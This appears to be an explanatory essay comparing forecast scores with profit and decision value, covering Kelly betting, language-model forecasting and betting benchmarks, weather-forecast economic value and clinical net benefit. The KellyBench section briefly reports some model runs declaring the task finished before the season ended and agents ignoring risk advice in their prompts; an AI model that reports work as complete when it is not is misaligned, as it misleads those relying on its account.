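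A bettor with a poor log loss can still beat a calibrated price by knowing something that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose every match is priced at 0.5, but half have a true probability of 0.6 and half 0.4. The price is calibrated. B says 0.9 for the first kind of match and 0.1 for the second, and earns 0.2 per unit staked on average on both. B's log loss is 0.984, compared with the market's 0.693, but B can tell the two kinds apart. Reading B's 0.9 as 0.6 and B's 0.1 as 0.4 gives a log loss of 0.673, which is better than the market's.

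Kelly's identity shows that such a correction is always possible in a market without a margin, as long as prices stay away from 0 and 1. If a bettor expects to profit with fixed stakes, staking a small enough share of their wealth on the same bets will make their wealth grow. Those stakes are the full Kelly stakes for a forecast that moves the market price slightly in the direction of each bet. Because the bettor's wealth grows, this forecast must have a lower expected log loss than the market. A forecast with a worse log loss than the market's can be profitable, as Hubáček and Šír say, but combining it with the market price can then produce a forecast with a better log loss than the market's.

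### Whether to maximise log wealth

Kelly insisted that his rule had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. With probability one, a Kelly gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stays ahead. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this is no reason to adopt the rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 article, he concedes that the log bettor will almost certainly beat him in the long run, but he prefers to bet according to his own taste for risk. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts that these points are correct in theory but says they don't make the method less useful in practice. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected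 return of 14%, full Kelly turned 1,000 into a median of 17,269, against 8,043 for half Kelly. But the worst full Kelly run ended with 18, and 13% of full Kelly runs failed to make a profit.

People with other tastes for risk may bet very differently, even if they agree on the probabilities. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* shows that a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth should put everything on a single horse. In the earlier example, someone who knew that the true probability was 0.6 would stake everything on every bet, and would almost certainly have no money left after 100 bets. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (a different Samuelson) and Steiner (2026) prove that extremely unlikely records generally drive the choices of long-term investors who maximise something other than log wealth. Many such investors act like Kelly bettors with distorted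 beliefs. For example, an investor who values wealth w at −1/w, which makes losses hurt more than they do for a log bettor, would bet as if the event's probability were 0.55 and stake 10% of wealth, about half the Kelly stake. This investor's payoff still defines a proper score, though a different one from log loss.

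## Results from betting and prediction markets

The Kelly identity is exact, but only for one staking rule in a market without a margin. Real bettors pay margins, choose their own stakes and have good and bad luck, so their profits alone are weak evidence of how good their forecasts are. Several research groups have now measured bettors' profits and scored their forecasts.

### Statistical models against bookmakers

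Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine Learning for Sports Betting*, trained models to predict NBA games and used them to bet on one season. The models they chose for calibration returned +34.69% on average, and those they chose for accuracy returned −35.17%. Accuracy, the share of winners predicted correctly, is a poor guide for a bettor because it ignores how far a model's probability is from the one implied by the bookmaker's odds. They compared only these two criteria, so we don't know whether choosing models by their past betting profit would have worked better than either. One season is also a small sample, and a 35% edge over NBA bookmakers probably wouldn't last.

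Hubáček and Šír used a longer record of 9,093 NBA games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. They trained each model only on earlier seasons and gave it basic player statistics, deliberately less information than a bookmaker has. Before they added any reward for differing from the odds, the model predicted 67.6% of winners. Betting equal stakes on its forecasts lost about 5%, close to the margin many of the bookmakers charged. Betting on the same forecasts roughly broke even when a portfolio rule set the stakes by weighing expected profit against risk.

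Adding the bookmakers' odds as an input raised the model's accuracy to 68.8%. The loss from betting equal stakes fell to just under 4%, but the portfolio rule still only broke even.

Hubáček and Šír conclude that rewarding the model for differing from the odds works well enough in practice to show that their idea is viable. However, their standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 points come from ten training runs on the same games, so they leave out the luck in how those games turned out. At roughly even odds, that luck alone gives the average return on 9,093 equal bets a standard error of about 1 point.

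Benter, by contrast, pulled his horse-racing forecasts towards the odds by blending in the public's probabilities. Grady and colleagues point out that the odds contain information missing from the bettor's own model, so blending corrects some of the model's errors before the bettor stakes any money. If the blend scores no better than the odds alone, the model probably contains no useful information that the odds lack.

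### Language models as forecasters

For Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues gave 23 language models the same news summaries and current market prices, and asked them for probabilities. The questions covered 72,136 yes/no contracts on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. To measure returns, they spent $1 on each contract, buying whichever side was cheaper relative to the model's forecast. A return of 0.943 means that each dollar spent returned 94.3 cents on average. The table shows the five models they highlight, with 95% intervals.

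| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

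GPT-5 is best and Llama-4-Scout worst on both the Brier score and the return, and their intervals don't overlap on either. The models between them rank differently on the two measures, with Grok-4 second on the Brier score but fourth on return. This could easily be chance, since the interval for Claude's return (0.81 to 1.01) contains the average returns of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini. Calibration error is a worse guide than the Brier score to which models are best and worst. The market price has the highest calibration error in the table but the second-best Brier score, while Llama-4-Scout is better calibrated than the market and does worst on everything else.

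None of the five models broke even. A bettor who repeated the market's probabilities would also have lost about 10%, so a model needed an advantage over the market price to break even. Several models had better Brier scores than the market well before an event resolved, but the market's scores became better than theirs as news came in during the last hours.

The models in Prophet Arena could see the market price, so they could match the market's score partly by copying that price. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) hid the price in *ForecastGym*. They took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people trade yes/no contracts, starting on 14 September 2026. Every two days they saved what four web search services returned for each question. After the events, they replayed the saved results to models released before the questions opened, so that every model worked from the same evidence.

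On the 144 settled questions, the market's last price before the deadline had a Brier score of 0.176. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.217, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.220 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions settled, scored 0.208, and its answers showed no sign of memorized outcomes.

The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. The models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets and fell behind on questions such as album sales and review scores. For one album, every search service found projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market put the probability of more than 50,000 at 0.99. The album sold 61,000. Where the models trailed the market badly, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as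 to misreading. They relied on a language model that knew the outcomes to make this judgment.

Tao and colleagues also ran a version of Benter's test. Even a blend weighted towards the market price scored worse than the price alone, which suggests that the models' forecasts contained little information that the price didn't already reflect. The trading results are consistent with this. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 0.05, the researchers bought $1 of the side the forecast favoured and sold two days later. All four models lost money, three of them significantly, because prices tended to move away from their forecasts. Holding the contracts until they settled reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them.

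When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the prices and choose its own trades, its disagreement with the market fell by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's, and it made no significant profit.

### Language models betting through a season

In Prophet Arena, a fixed rule turned each forecast into a bet. In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues had the models decide how much to bet as well. Each model started with a bankroll and tried to grow it as much as possible over the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. It received decades of match results and odds and detailed player statistics, and could write code and train its own prediction models. It then bet on wins, draws or the number of goals at real bookmakers' odds, and got the new results before the next matchday. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, of a penny or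 more.

Five models, all since superseded, each bet through the season five times. The table's last column gives each model's log loss minus the market's, on the bets that the model placed.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per run | Log loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
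| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

The models rank in the same order by log loss as by returns, except for the tie at the top. All five predicted worse than the market, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Grady and colleagues therefore consider poor prediction the main cause of the losses, and say that poor risk management often made them worse.

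The Kelly identity gives a rough estimate of the losses these predictions could have caused. Without any margin, a bettor who used GPT-5.4's probabilities and staked the full Kelly amount on 115 bets would have lost 115 × 0.016, or 1.8 nats, leaving about 16% of the bankroll. Opus's probabilities and 202 bets would have left only 4%. These estimates ignore differences between runs and treat bets on the same day as if they were placed one after another. Both models actually kept around 90%, probably because they staked much less. Opus consistently used fractional Kelly, and in one run GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no edge.

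The bookmaker's margin accounted for some of what they lost. At a margin of 5.3%, someone with no edge who staked 1% of the starting bankroll on each of 115 bets would expect to lose about 6% of that bankroll.

Execution failed more clearly in other runs. In seven of the 25, the model wrote code for Kelly stakes but never called it when betting, and in nine it used no principled way of setting stakes. In eight, it declared the task finished before the season ended. Six runs lost all their money. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but couldn't use it because of repeated formatting errors, and it ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

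Prediction errors were even more common. In 22 runs, the models systematically misjudged draws and outsiders, and in 22 they had no general method for teams newly promoted to the league. Luton had not played in the league during the three decades covered by the data, so a model's apparent edge on Luton could come from its own error. A bettor who looks for the largest gaps between forecast and price tends to select such errors, as in the optimizer's curse. In one GLM-5 run, the model identified the problem on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

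Most runs had several of these faults at once, so the counts don't show how much each fault contributed to the losses. Giving the models better instructions doesn't separate the causes either. When Grady and colleagues showed Opus the checklist that experts had used to grade its strategy, its average return over three runs rose to −0.7%. But the checklist covered both prediction and staking, and Opus followed only some of it.

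The task may be possible despite these losses. A person with two years of experience in football modelling spent a week on it and made a 5.1% return, though from only 39 bets. Dixon–Coles, a statistical method from 1997, lost 15.4%, less than three of the five language models lost.

### The same forecasts with different bets

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four chatbots to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok predicted about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.4705 and 0.4706 (summed over win, draw and loss) and log losses of 0.806 and 0.803. But they bet very differently, and Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked while Grok gained 10.3%.

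The difference came from their choice of bets. Claude placed 73 bets and went against the market's favourite in 58% of them, often staking more when it was less confident. Grok bet on every match, backed the favourite in all but five, and staked more when it was more confident. Favourites happened to win more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%, the same as Grok's bets. A tournament with more upsets could have reversed the result.

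A cleaner test keeps the forecasts fixed and changes only the trading rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with decisions its trading agent, Raven, had made on Polymarket.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looked underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the apparent edge | 58 | −55.5% |
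| $10 on each contract with an edge above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on each trade that passed Raven's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| The trades that passed, with capped quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on the resolved trades, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Staking more on the largest apparent edges made the loss five times as large, so many of those edges must have been errors. The profit in the last row shows how much the trading rule can matter, but it comes from 42 trades, some of which Wang and colleagues valued at current prices because the events hadn't resolved. They also designed the winning rule themselves. When they added 90 earlier trades and went back to $10 stakes, the return was 5.9%, with a 95% interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

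*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) tests betting rules on a much larger set of 94,453 forecasts from 18 models. It also explains why a forecaster who beats the market's score can lose money with equal stakes. Suppose ten contracts all cost 0.5. On nine of them, the forecast is 0.55 and the true probability is 0.45. On the tenth, both are 0.9. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.241, better than the market's 0.25. But if the forecaster bets one unit on each contract, the expected loss is 0.1 on each of the nine and the expected gain is 0.8 on the tenth, for a total expected loss of 0.1. The tenth forecast improves the score enough to outweigh the other nine, but equal stakes put no more money on it than on each of the others.

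The remedy is to bet more where the disagreement is larger. If the price is m and the bettor's belief is b, the bettor buys 2(b − m) contracts, or the corresponding number of opposite contracts if b is below m. Without trading costs, the profit on each event is then:

profit = market's Brier score − bettor's Brier score + (b − m)²

Like the Kelly identity, this holds whatever the outcome. In the example, the nine bad bets now lose 0.045 in total and the good one gains 0.32. The last term is never negative, so anyone with a better Brier score than the market makes a profit. A bettor with a worse score can also profit if the disagreement term is large enough, as it is for the forecaster who says 0.9 when the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. Gu and colleagues derive a similar rule for every strictly proper score and prove that essentially no other kind of rule guarantees a profit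 to everyone who beats the market on that score.

They then applied the Brier version to the models' forecasts. The table shows the results for five of the strongest forecasters, with the two parts of the profit as percentages of the money spent. B and C are different prompts for the same model.

| Forecaster | From the score | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
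| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

GPT-5.5 with prompt B scored worse than the market but still made a profit, with a 95% interval from 2% to 33%. The interval for prompt C includes zero. The prompt B result is better evidence than a single invented example that a forecaster can score worse than the market and still make money.

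With full Kelly stakes on the same forecasts, four of the five forecasters lost practically everything. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained more than 1,200%, but the interval included both near-total loss and gains of millions of per cent. Gu and colleagues blame Kelly's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the four losing forecasters had a lower log loss than the market, which implies a profit under the Kelly identity. The identity leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices and the effect of holding many bets at once, which may explain why these two lost money instead.

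Gu and colleagues also created four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score, slightly better than the market's. Under the Brier rule they gained between 38% and 49%, depending on how often and how strongly they disagreed with the price. Four others, which shared a score slightly worse than the market's, lost between 30% and 77%. Even with the trading rule fixed, the Brier score did not determine the size of the profit or loss.

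The betting rule that worked for Gu and colleagues is very similar to the one that lost 55.5% for Wang and colleagues. Both bet in proportion to the edge, but the results differed because the forecasts differed in quality. Betting more when a forecast is further from the market's odds helps if those disagreements contain information, but causes heavy losses if they are mostly mistakes. Most of the 18 models that Gu and colleagues tested lost money.

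The simulated returns are also likely to be higher than a real trader's, because the simulation assumes that bets don't move the price. In a live trial on Kalshi, where one of the researchers works, a Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24% instead of 80%.

Agents that controlled the whole process have done worse. In Prediction Arena, a trial described by Wang and colleagues, six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%, and often ignored the advice about risk in their prompts. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent based on the small model GPT-4.1 nano placed 603 orders and lost 2.8%. A simple rule based on recent price swings made a profit, though mostly from one volatile Bitcoin market.

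### How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

Many of these returns come from fewer bets than it takes to rule out luck. Suppose a bettor makes an average profit of e per unit staked, and the result of a single bet has a standard deviation of s. After n independent bets of equal size, the average return has a standard error of s/√n. To have an 80% chance of finding a profit that is significant at the usual 5% level, the bettor needs e to be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

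number of bets = (2.8 × s / e)²

For a contract with price m and true probability p, the standard deviation of the return per dollar staked is s = √(p(1 − p))/m. When p is close to m, s is about 1 at a price of 0.5 and about 3 at a price of 0.1. It is larger at the lower price because a bet on an outsider usually loses but occasionally pays a lot.

| True average profit | Bets needed at a price of 0.5 | Bets needed at a price of 0.1 |
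|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,600 | 180,000 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 29,000 |
| 10% | 780 | 7,700 |
| 20% | 190 | 2,100 |

Someone with a 5% edge who placed one even-money bet on each of the 380 matches in a Premier League season would need more than eight seasons to demonstrate that edge. The human expert in KellyBench returned about 5% on 39 bets, where the standard error would be around 16 percentage points.

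For the World Cup, the hit rates and returns imply standard errors of about 14 points for Claude and 8 for Grok, assuming equal stakes. Neither return is clearly different from zero. In ForecastGym, a model that bet once on each of the 144 questions at even odds would have needed an edge of about 23% to be reasonably sure of a significant result, so the lack of significant profits rules out only very large edges. The models' significantly worse Brier scores are stronger evidence.

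Comparing log loss can take more data than measuring profit. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a forecaster correctly puts the probability at 0.525. Showing a profit with equal stakes takes about 3,100 bets, but showing a lower log loss than the market takes about 12,500. The log loss gap is the growth rate of a full Kelly bettor, and with such a small edge, half of the expected gain is lost to fluctuations in the bankroll. It's much easier to show that a forecaster is bad, because large errors produce large gaps in log loss.

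Repeating a simulation averages out the randomness in a model's own choices, but not the peculiarities of the season it bets on. In KellyBench, all five runs of each model bet on the same season, which had 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97. When Grady and colleagues resampled Opus's daily results to create imaginary seasons, about a third of them ended in profit, even though the average run had lost money.

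Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the randomness of the models directly by having agents trade US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. Holding the market or popular types of stock accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs made a significant profit from choosing individual stocks. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average against random stocks from the same sector on the same day, where 50 would mean no skill.

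These agents chose trades without stating probabilities, so the results can't establish whether better forecasts would have earned more. The test also shows how easily people can mistake a rising market for good judgment. Holding equal amounts of the 56 stocks in the test would have returned 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because Wang had picked companies that are large today.

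Simulations of the past can also include information that was not available at the time. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, because it could trade at the closing price on news that came out later that evening. With the correct publication times, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated web searches for 60 questions after the events. Even with its date filter on, one search service returned pages that practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. With that service's results, Gemini's Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.224 on the results saved before the events.

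The training data for the models in KellyBench may also have included information about the 2023–24 season. One GPT-5.4 run recalled a score but then followed its statistical model instead. Such leaks usually help the bettor, so they can't explain why the models lost money, but they do make simulated profits less trustworthy than simulated losses.

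## Results from weather forecasting and medicine

Meteorologists and medical statisticians usually calculate what forecasts are worth instead of measuring actual profits, as bettors do. They take a record of forecasts and outcomes, assume a cost for each action, and work out the total cost to a user who acted on every forecast.

### The value of a weather forecast

A weather forecast is only worth something if it improves on what people could do without it. Meteorologists therefore compare it with climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. A user who knows only that frequency will either always buy protection or never buy it, whichever is cheaper. A user with perfect foresight would buy it only when bad weather was coming. *Predictability and economic value*, from ECMWF, places each forecast on a scale between these two:

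value = (expense with climatology − expense with forecast) / (expense with climatology − expense with perfect foresight)

Frost comes to the frosty valley on 30% of nights. A grower whose heaters cost 20 a night and prevent a loss of 100 would light them every night if guided only by climatology. Perfect forecasts would cut the average nightly expense from 20 to 6, because the grower would light the heaters only on frosty nights. The sky-watcher's forecasts cut it to 15, which saves 5 of a possible 14, so their value to this grower is 5/14, or 0.36.

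For a given user and climate, the value of the forecasts depends on their hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of frosts for which the grower lit the heaters, and the false alarm rate is the share of frost-free nights on which the grower lit them. A single accuracy score can't determine both rates.

In a 1987 paper on the cost-loss setting, Murphy and Ehrendorfer found that forecasts with the same Brier score can vary in value, and that value can even fall as accuracy rises. For example, another forecaster in the valley might recognise only the coldest tenth of nights. This forecaster says 0.9 on those nights and 0.23 on the rest, and is calibrated. The Brier score is 0.17, the same as the sky-watcher's.

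| Cost of heaters | Value of the sky-watcher | Value of the cold-night forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the cold-night forecaster could correctly say 0.95 instead of 0.9, the Brier score would fall to 0.163, better than the sky-watcher's. The grower whose heaters cost 20 would still not benefit from these forecasts, because both probabilities are above 0.2.

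The two forecasters are equally useful only when their value is averaged across users. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with working out, in 1966, the average value of forecasts over all cost-loss ratios. If users' ratios are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and everyone stands to lose the same amount, two forecasters with the same Brier score save their users the same total. In the valley, that total is 19% of what perfect forecasts would save.

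### Real weather forecasts

With real forecasts, too, the more valuable of two can depend on the user. In *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting, compared an ensemble with a single run of its model. Both forecast whether a standard upper-air pressure measurement over the Northern Hemisphere would fall within certain ranges. One day ahead, most users could gain more from the ensemble, except those whose potential losses were about two to five times the cost of protection, which corresponds to probability thresholds of about 0.2 to 0.5.

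In a comparison by Palmer and Richardson, ECMWF's ensemble was worth more than its single high-resolution forecast at every threshold. The single forecast was worth no more than climatology to users with very low or very high thresholds. It is a yes-or-no forecast, so everyone gets the same warnings, but someone with a threshold of 0.02 needs a warning even when the event is unlikely. Adding typical past errors to the single forecast turns it into a probability forecast and makes it more valuable, but the ensemble was still better in the medium range.

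*On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* examines an orchard with three possible actions and three kinds of weather, including frosts and harder freezes. It illustrates an earlier result that, when there are more than two kinds of weather, a more accurate forecast can be less valuable to its user.

These calculations all assume a user who knows how good the forecasts are and always chooses the best action given them. *What is the true value of forecasts?* instead models users who learn from experience whether to rely on a forecast. These users get less value from it, and they lose the most at intermediate thresholds and with forecasts of moderate skill. This result comes from a psychological theory of learning, so it doesn't measure how much value real users lose.

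### Net benefit

In medicine, the usual measure of a forecast's value is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start with a patient's decision threshold for treatment, and use it to infer how the patient weighs the two possible mistakes. A patient with a threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so an unnecessary treatment counts as 1/19 of a case found. For a threshold of t and n patients:

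net benefit = (sick patients treated)/n − (healthy patients treated)/n × t/(1 − t)

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin used it to compare models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. The method needs only the records used to test the models and a range of reasonable thresholds, not data on money or quality of life.

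In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) used net benefit to argue against the common practice of judging a test's clinical usefulness by its Brier score. They imagine two tests for a disease that is fatal if doctors miss it but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment. The first test catches 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for half of healthy patients. The second catches 50% of cases and gives a positive result for 5% of healthy patients. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, at a threshold of 5%.

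| Strategy | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sensitive test | 190 | 400 | 0.169 | 0.139 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.158 | 0.800 |
| Use the specific test | 100 | 40 | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

In the Brier scores for the two tests, each result counts as a calibrated forecast equal to the share of patients with that result who are sick. The specific test has the better score, but using it is worse than treating everyone. Log loss on the same forecasts is also better for the specific test (0.393) than for the sensitive one (0.418).

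However, much of the specific test's poor result comes from assuming that doctors leave everyone with a negative result untreated, as if their probability of disease were zero. Of the 860 patients with a negative result, 100 are sick, which is 12%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should treat them too, which means treating everyone. The sensitive test then still has the higher net benefit, so the Brier score still picks the wrong test, but the sensitive test's lead shrinks from 0.071 to 0.011.

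Assel and colleagues cite published studies that used Brier scores to support clinical recommendations. In one study of Zika infection, a test that caught 81% of cases had a much worse Brier score than one that caught 29%, because the first test also raised many more false alarms. Assel and colleagues say they use the score themselves in the early stages of building a model, but they object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a model or which of two models is better for patients.

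### When a model is worse than no model

Using a model is worse than treating no one if the disease rate among the patients it flags is below the threshold, and worse than treating everyone if the rate among the patients it clears is above the threshold, as with the specific test above. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* uses this reasoning to explain how miscalibration can make a model harmful, and warns that the curves may also cross by chance in a small sample.

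In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) simulated 500,000 patients at a time and distorted correct forecasts in different ways. Every distortion they tried lowered net benefit. Models were sometimes worse than using no model when they underestimated risk at a threshold below the disease's overall frequency, or overestimated it at a threshold above that frequency. Forecasts that were too extreme could do harm at thresholds on either side of the overall frequency. Forecasts that were too close to the overall frequency lost some benefit but never became harmful.

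Van Calster and Vickers also found this kind of harm with real patients. They built a model from the records of 150 men in Norway who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicted whether the remaining lymph node tissue was benign, in which case surgery would not help. When they tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, its forecasts were too extreme. Using the model was worse than assuming everyone had benign tissue at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than assuming no one did at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. The upper range probably matters more, since a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving it in place.

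Recalibrating the model removed the harm, but this result is somewhat optimistic because the correction was derived from and tested on the same Indiana patients. Van Calster and Vickers also cite a British study of a widely used heart-risk score. Between 7% and 9% of patients developed cardiovascular disease within ten years, but the score overestimated their risk. At treatment thresholds of about 20% and above, using the score was worse than treating no one.

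One of the two papers criticises a score that rewards calibration, and the other shows how much calibration matters. Both can be right, as results from Assel and colleagues for four simulated models show. The models rank patients identically and differ only in calibration. The disease again affects 20% of patients, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1579 at a threshold of 5%.

| Model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
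|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.1386 | 0.1595 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.1760 | 0.0921 |

The last two models have similar Brier scores. Both have a lower net benefit than the well-calibrated model, but the loss is more than fifty times as large for the model that severely underestimates risk as for the one that overestimates it. With a threshold as low as 5%, overestimating mostly raises forecasts that were already above the threshold, while underestimating pushes many sick patients below it. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that net benefit is most sensitive to miscalibration for patients whose risk is close to the threshold. Overall scores such as the Brier score also count errors far from the threshold.

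A miscalibrated model can beat both default strategies even when recalibration could substantially improve its net benefit. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point to such a case in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*.

### Averaging over thresholds

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that, at any single threshold, net benefit always favours the same model as the threshold loss that goes into the Brier score. The Brier score conflicted with net benefit in the work of Assel and colleagues because it averages this loss over all thresholds, including many that no doctor would use.

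In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) defend averaging loss over decision thresholds, but only over plausible ones. Developers often choose a model before they know which threshold its users will adopt, and different patients may reasonably want different thresholds. To average over thresholds between 5% and 20%, an evaluator raises every forecast below 5% to 5% and lowers every forecast above 20% to 20%, then computes the Brier score and subtracts the score perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average threshold loss within the range. A similar calculation works for log loss.

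Flores and colleagues tested this on breast cancer data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but the recommended risk threshold has varied between 1.66% and 3%. The researchers compared a standard machine-learning model with a version tuned to a threshold of 2%. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Measure | Standard model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.155 | 0.193 |
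| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss, thresholds from 1.66% to 3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| Brier score, thresholds from 1.66% to 3% only | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The tuned model had the worst overall log loss of the four models but the best results in the range that matters for treatment. This is a clear reversal on real data, but the models were weak. The standard model barely distinguished women with cancer from those without, with an AUC of 0.574, so its Brier score implies that at most about 2.7% of the women in the test data had cancer. Forecasting 2.7% for every woman would then have given a log loss of at most about 0.12, better than any of the four models. The models must therefore have been badly miscalibrated, and recalibration might have removed the conflict between the two rankings.

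Averaging also requires deciding how to compare one user's losses with another's. As Millard and colleagues explain, net benefit assigns the same loss to a missed case at every threshold. The Brier score instead keeps the sum of the losses from a missed case and an unnecessary treatment constant. If that sum is 2, the loss from a missed case is 1.9 at a threshold of 5% and 1 at a threshold of 50%.

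Neither assumption suits every set of users. Millard and colleagues consider a heart-risk model that doctors use to recommend lifestyle changes above one risk threshold and to add statins above a higher one. If the costs of the two treatments add up, the Brier score's assumption holds only if the statins have no benefit. The researchers recommend working out the costs for the actual treatments and patients, and weighting the thresholds accordingly.

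### Which measures to report

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that researchers always report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
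- a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the disease.

Van Calster and colleagues leave the Brier score and log loss off their list of recommended measures. They consider both useful for comparing models on the same data, but say that no purely statistical measure can show whether doctors should use a model. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX had predicted. Doctors from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for choosing more extensive surgery. Throughout that range, using ADNEX was still better than choosing the more extensive surgery for every woman or for none.

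At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. This gives a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone the more extensive surgery. The difference is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary operations per 1,000 women without missing any more cancers.

In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) also recommends reporting calibration and clinical utility alongside the Brier score, and comparing Brier scores only within the same population. In one example, a patient has a 10% risk. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, although many people would find the 25% forecast more sensible. Log loss would favor the 25% forecast, because the penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite if the event occurs.

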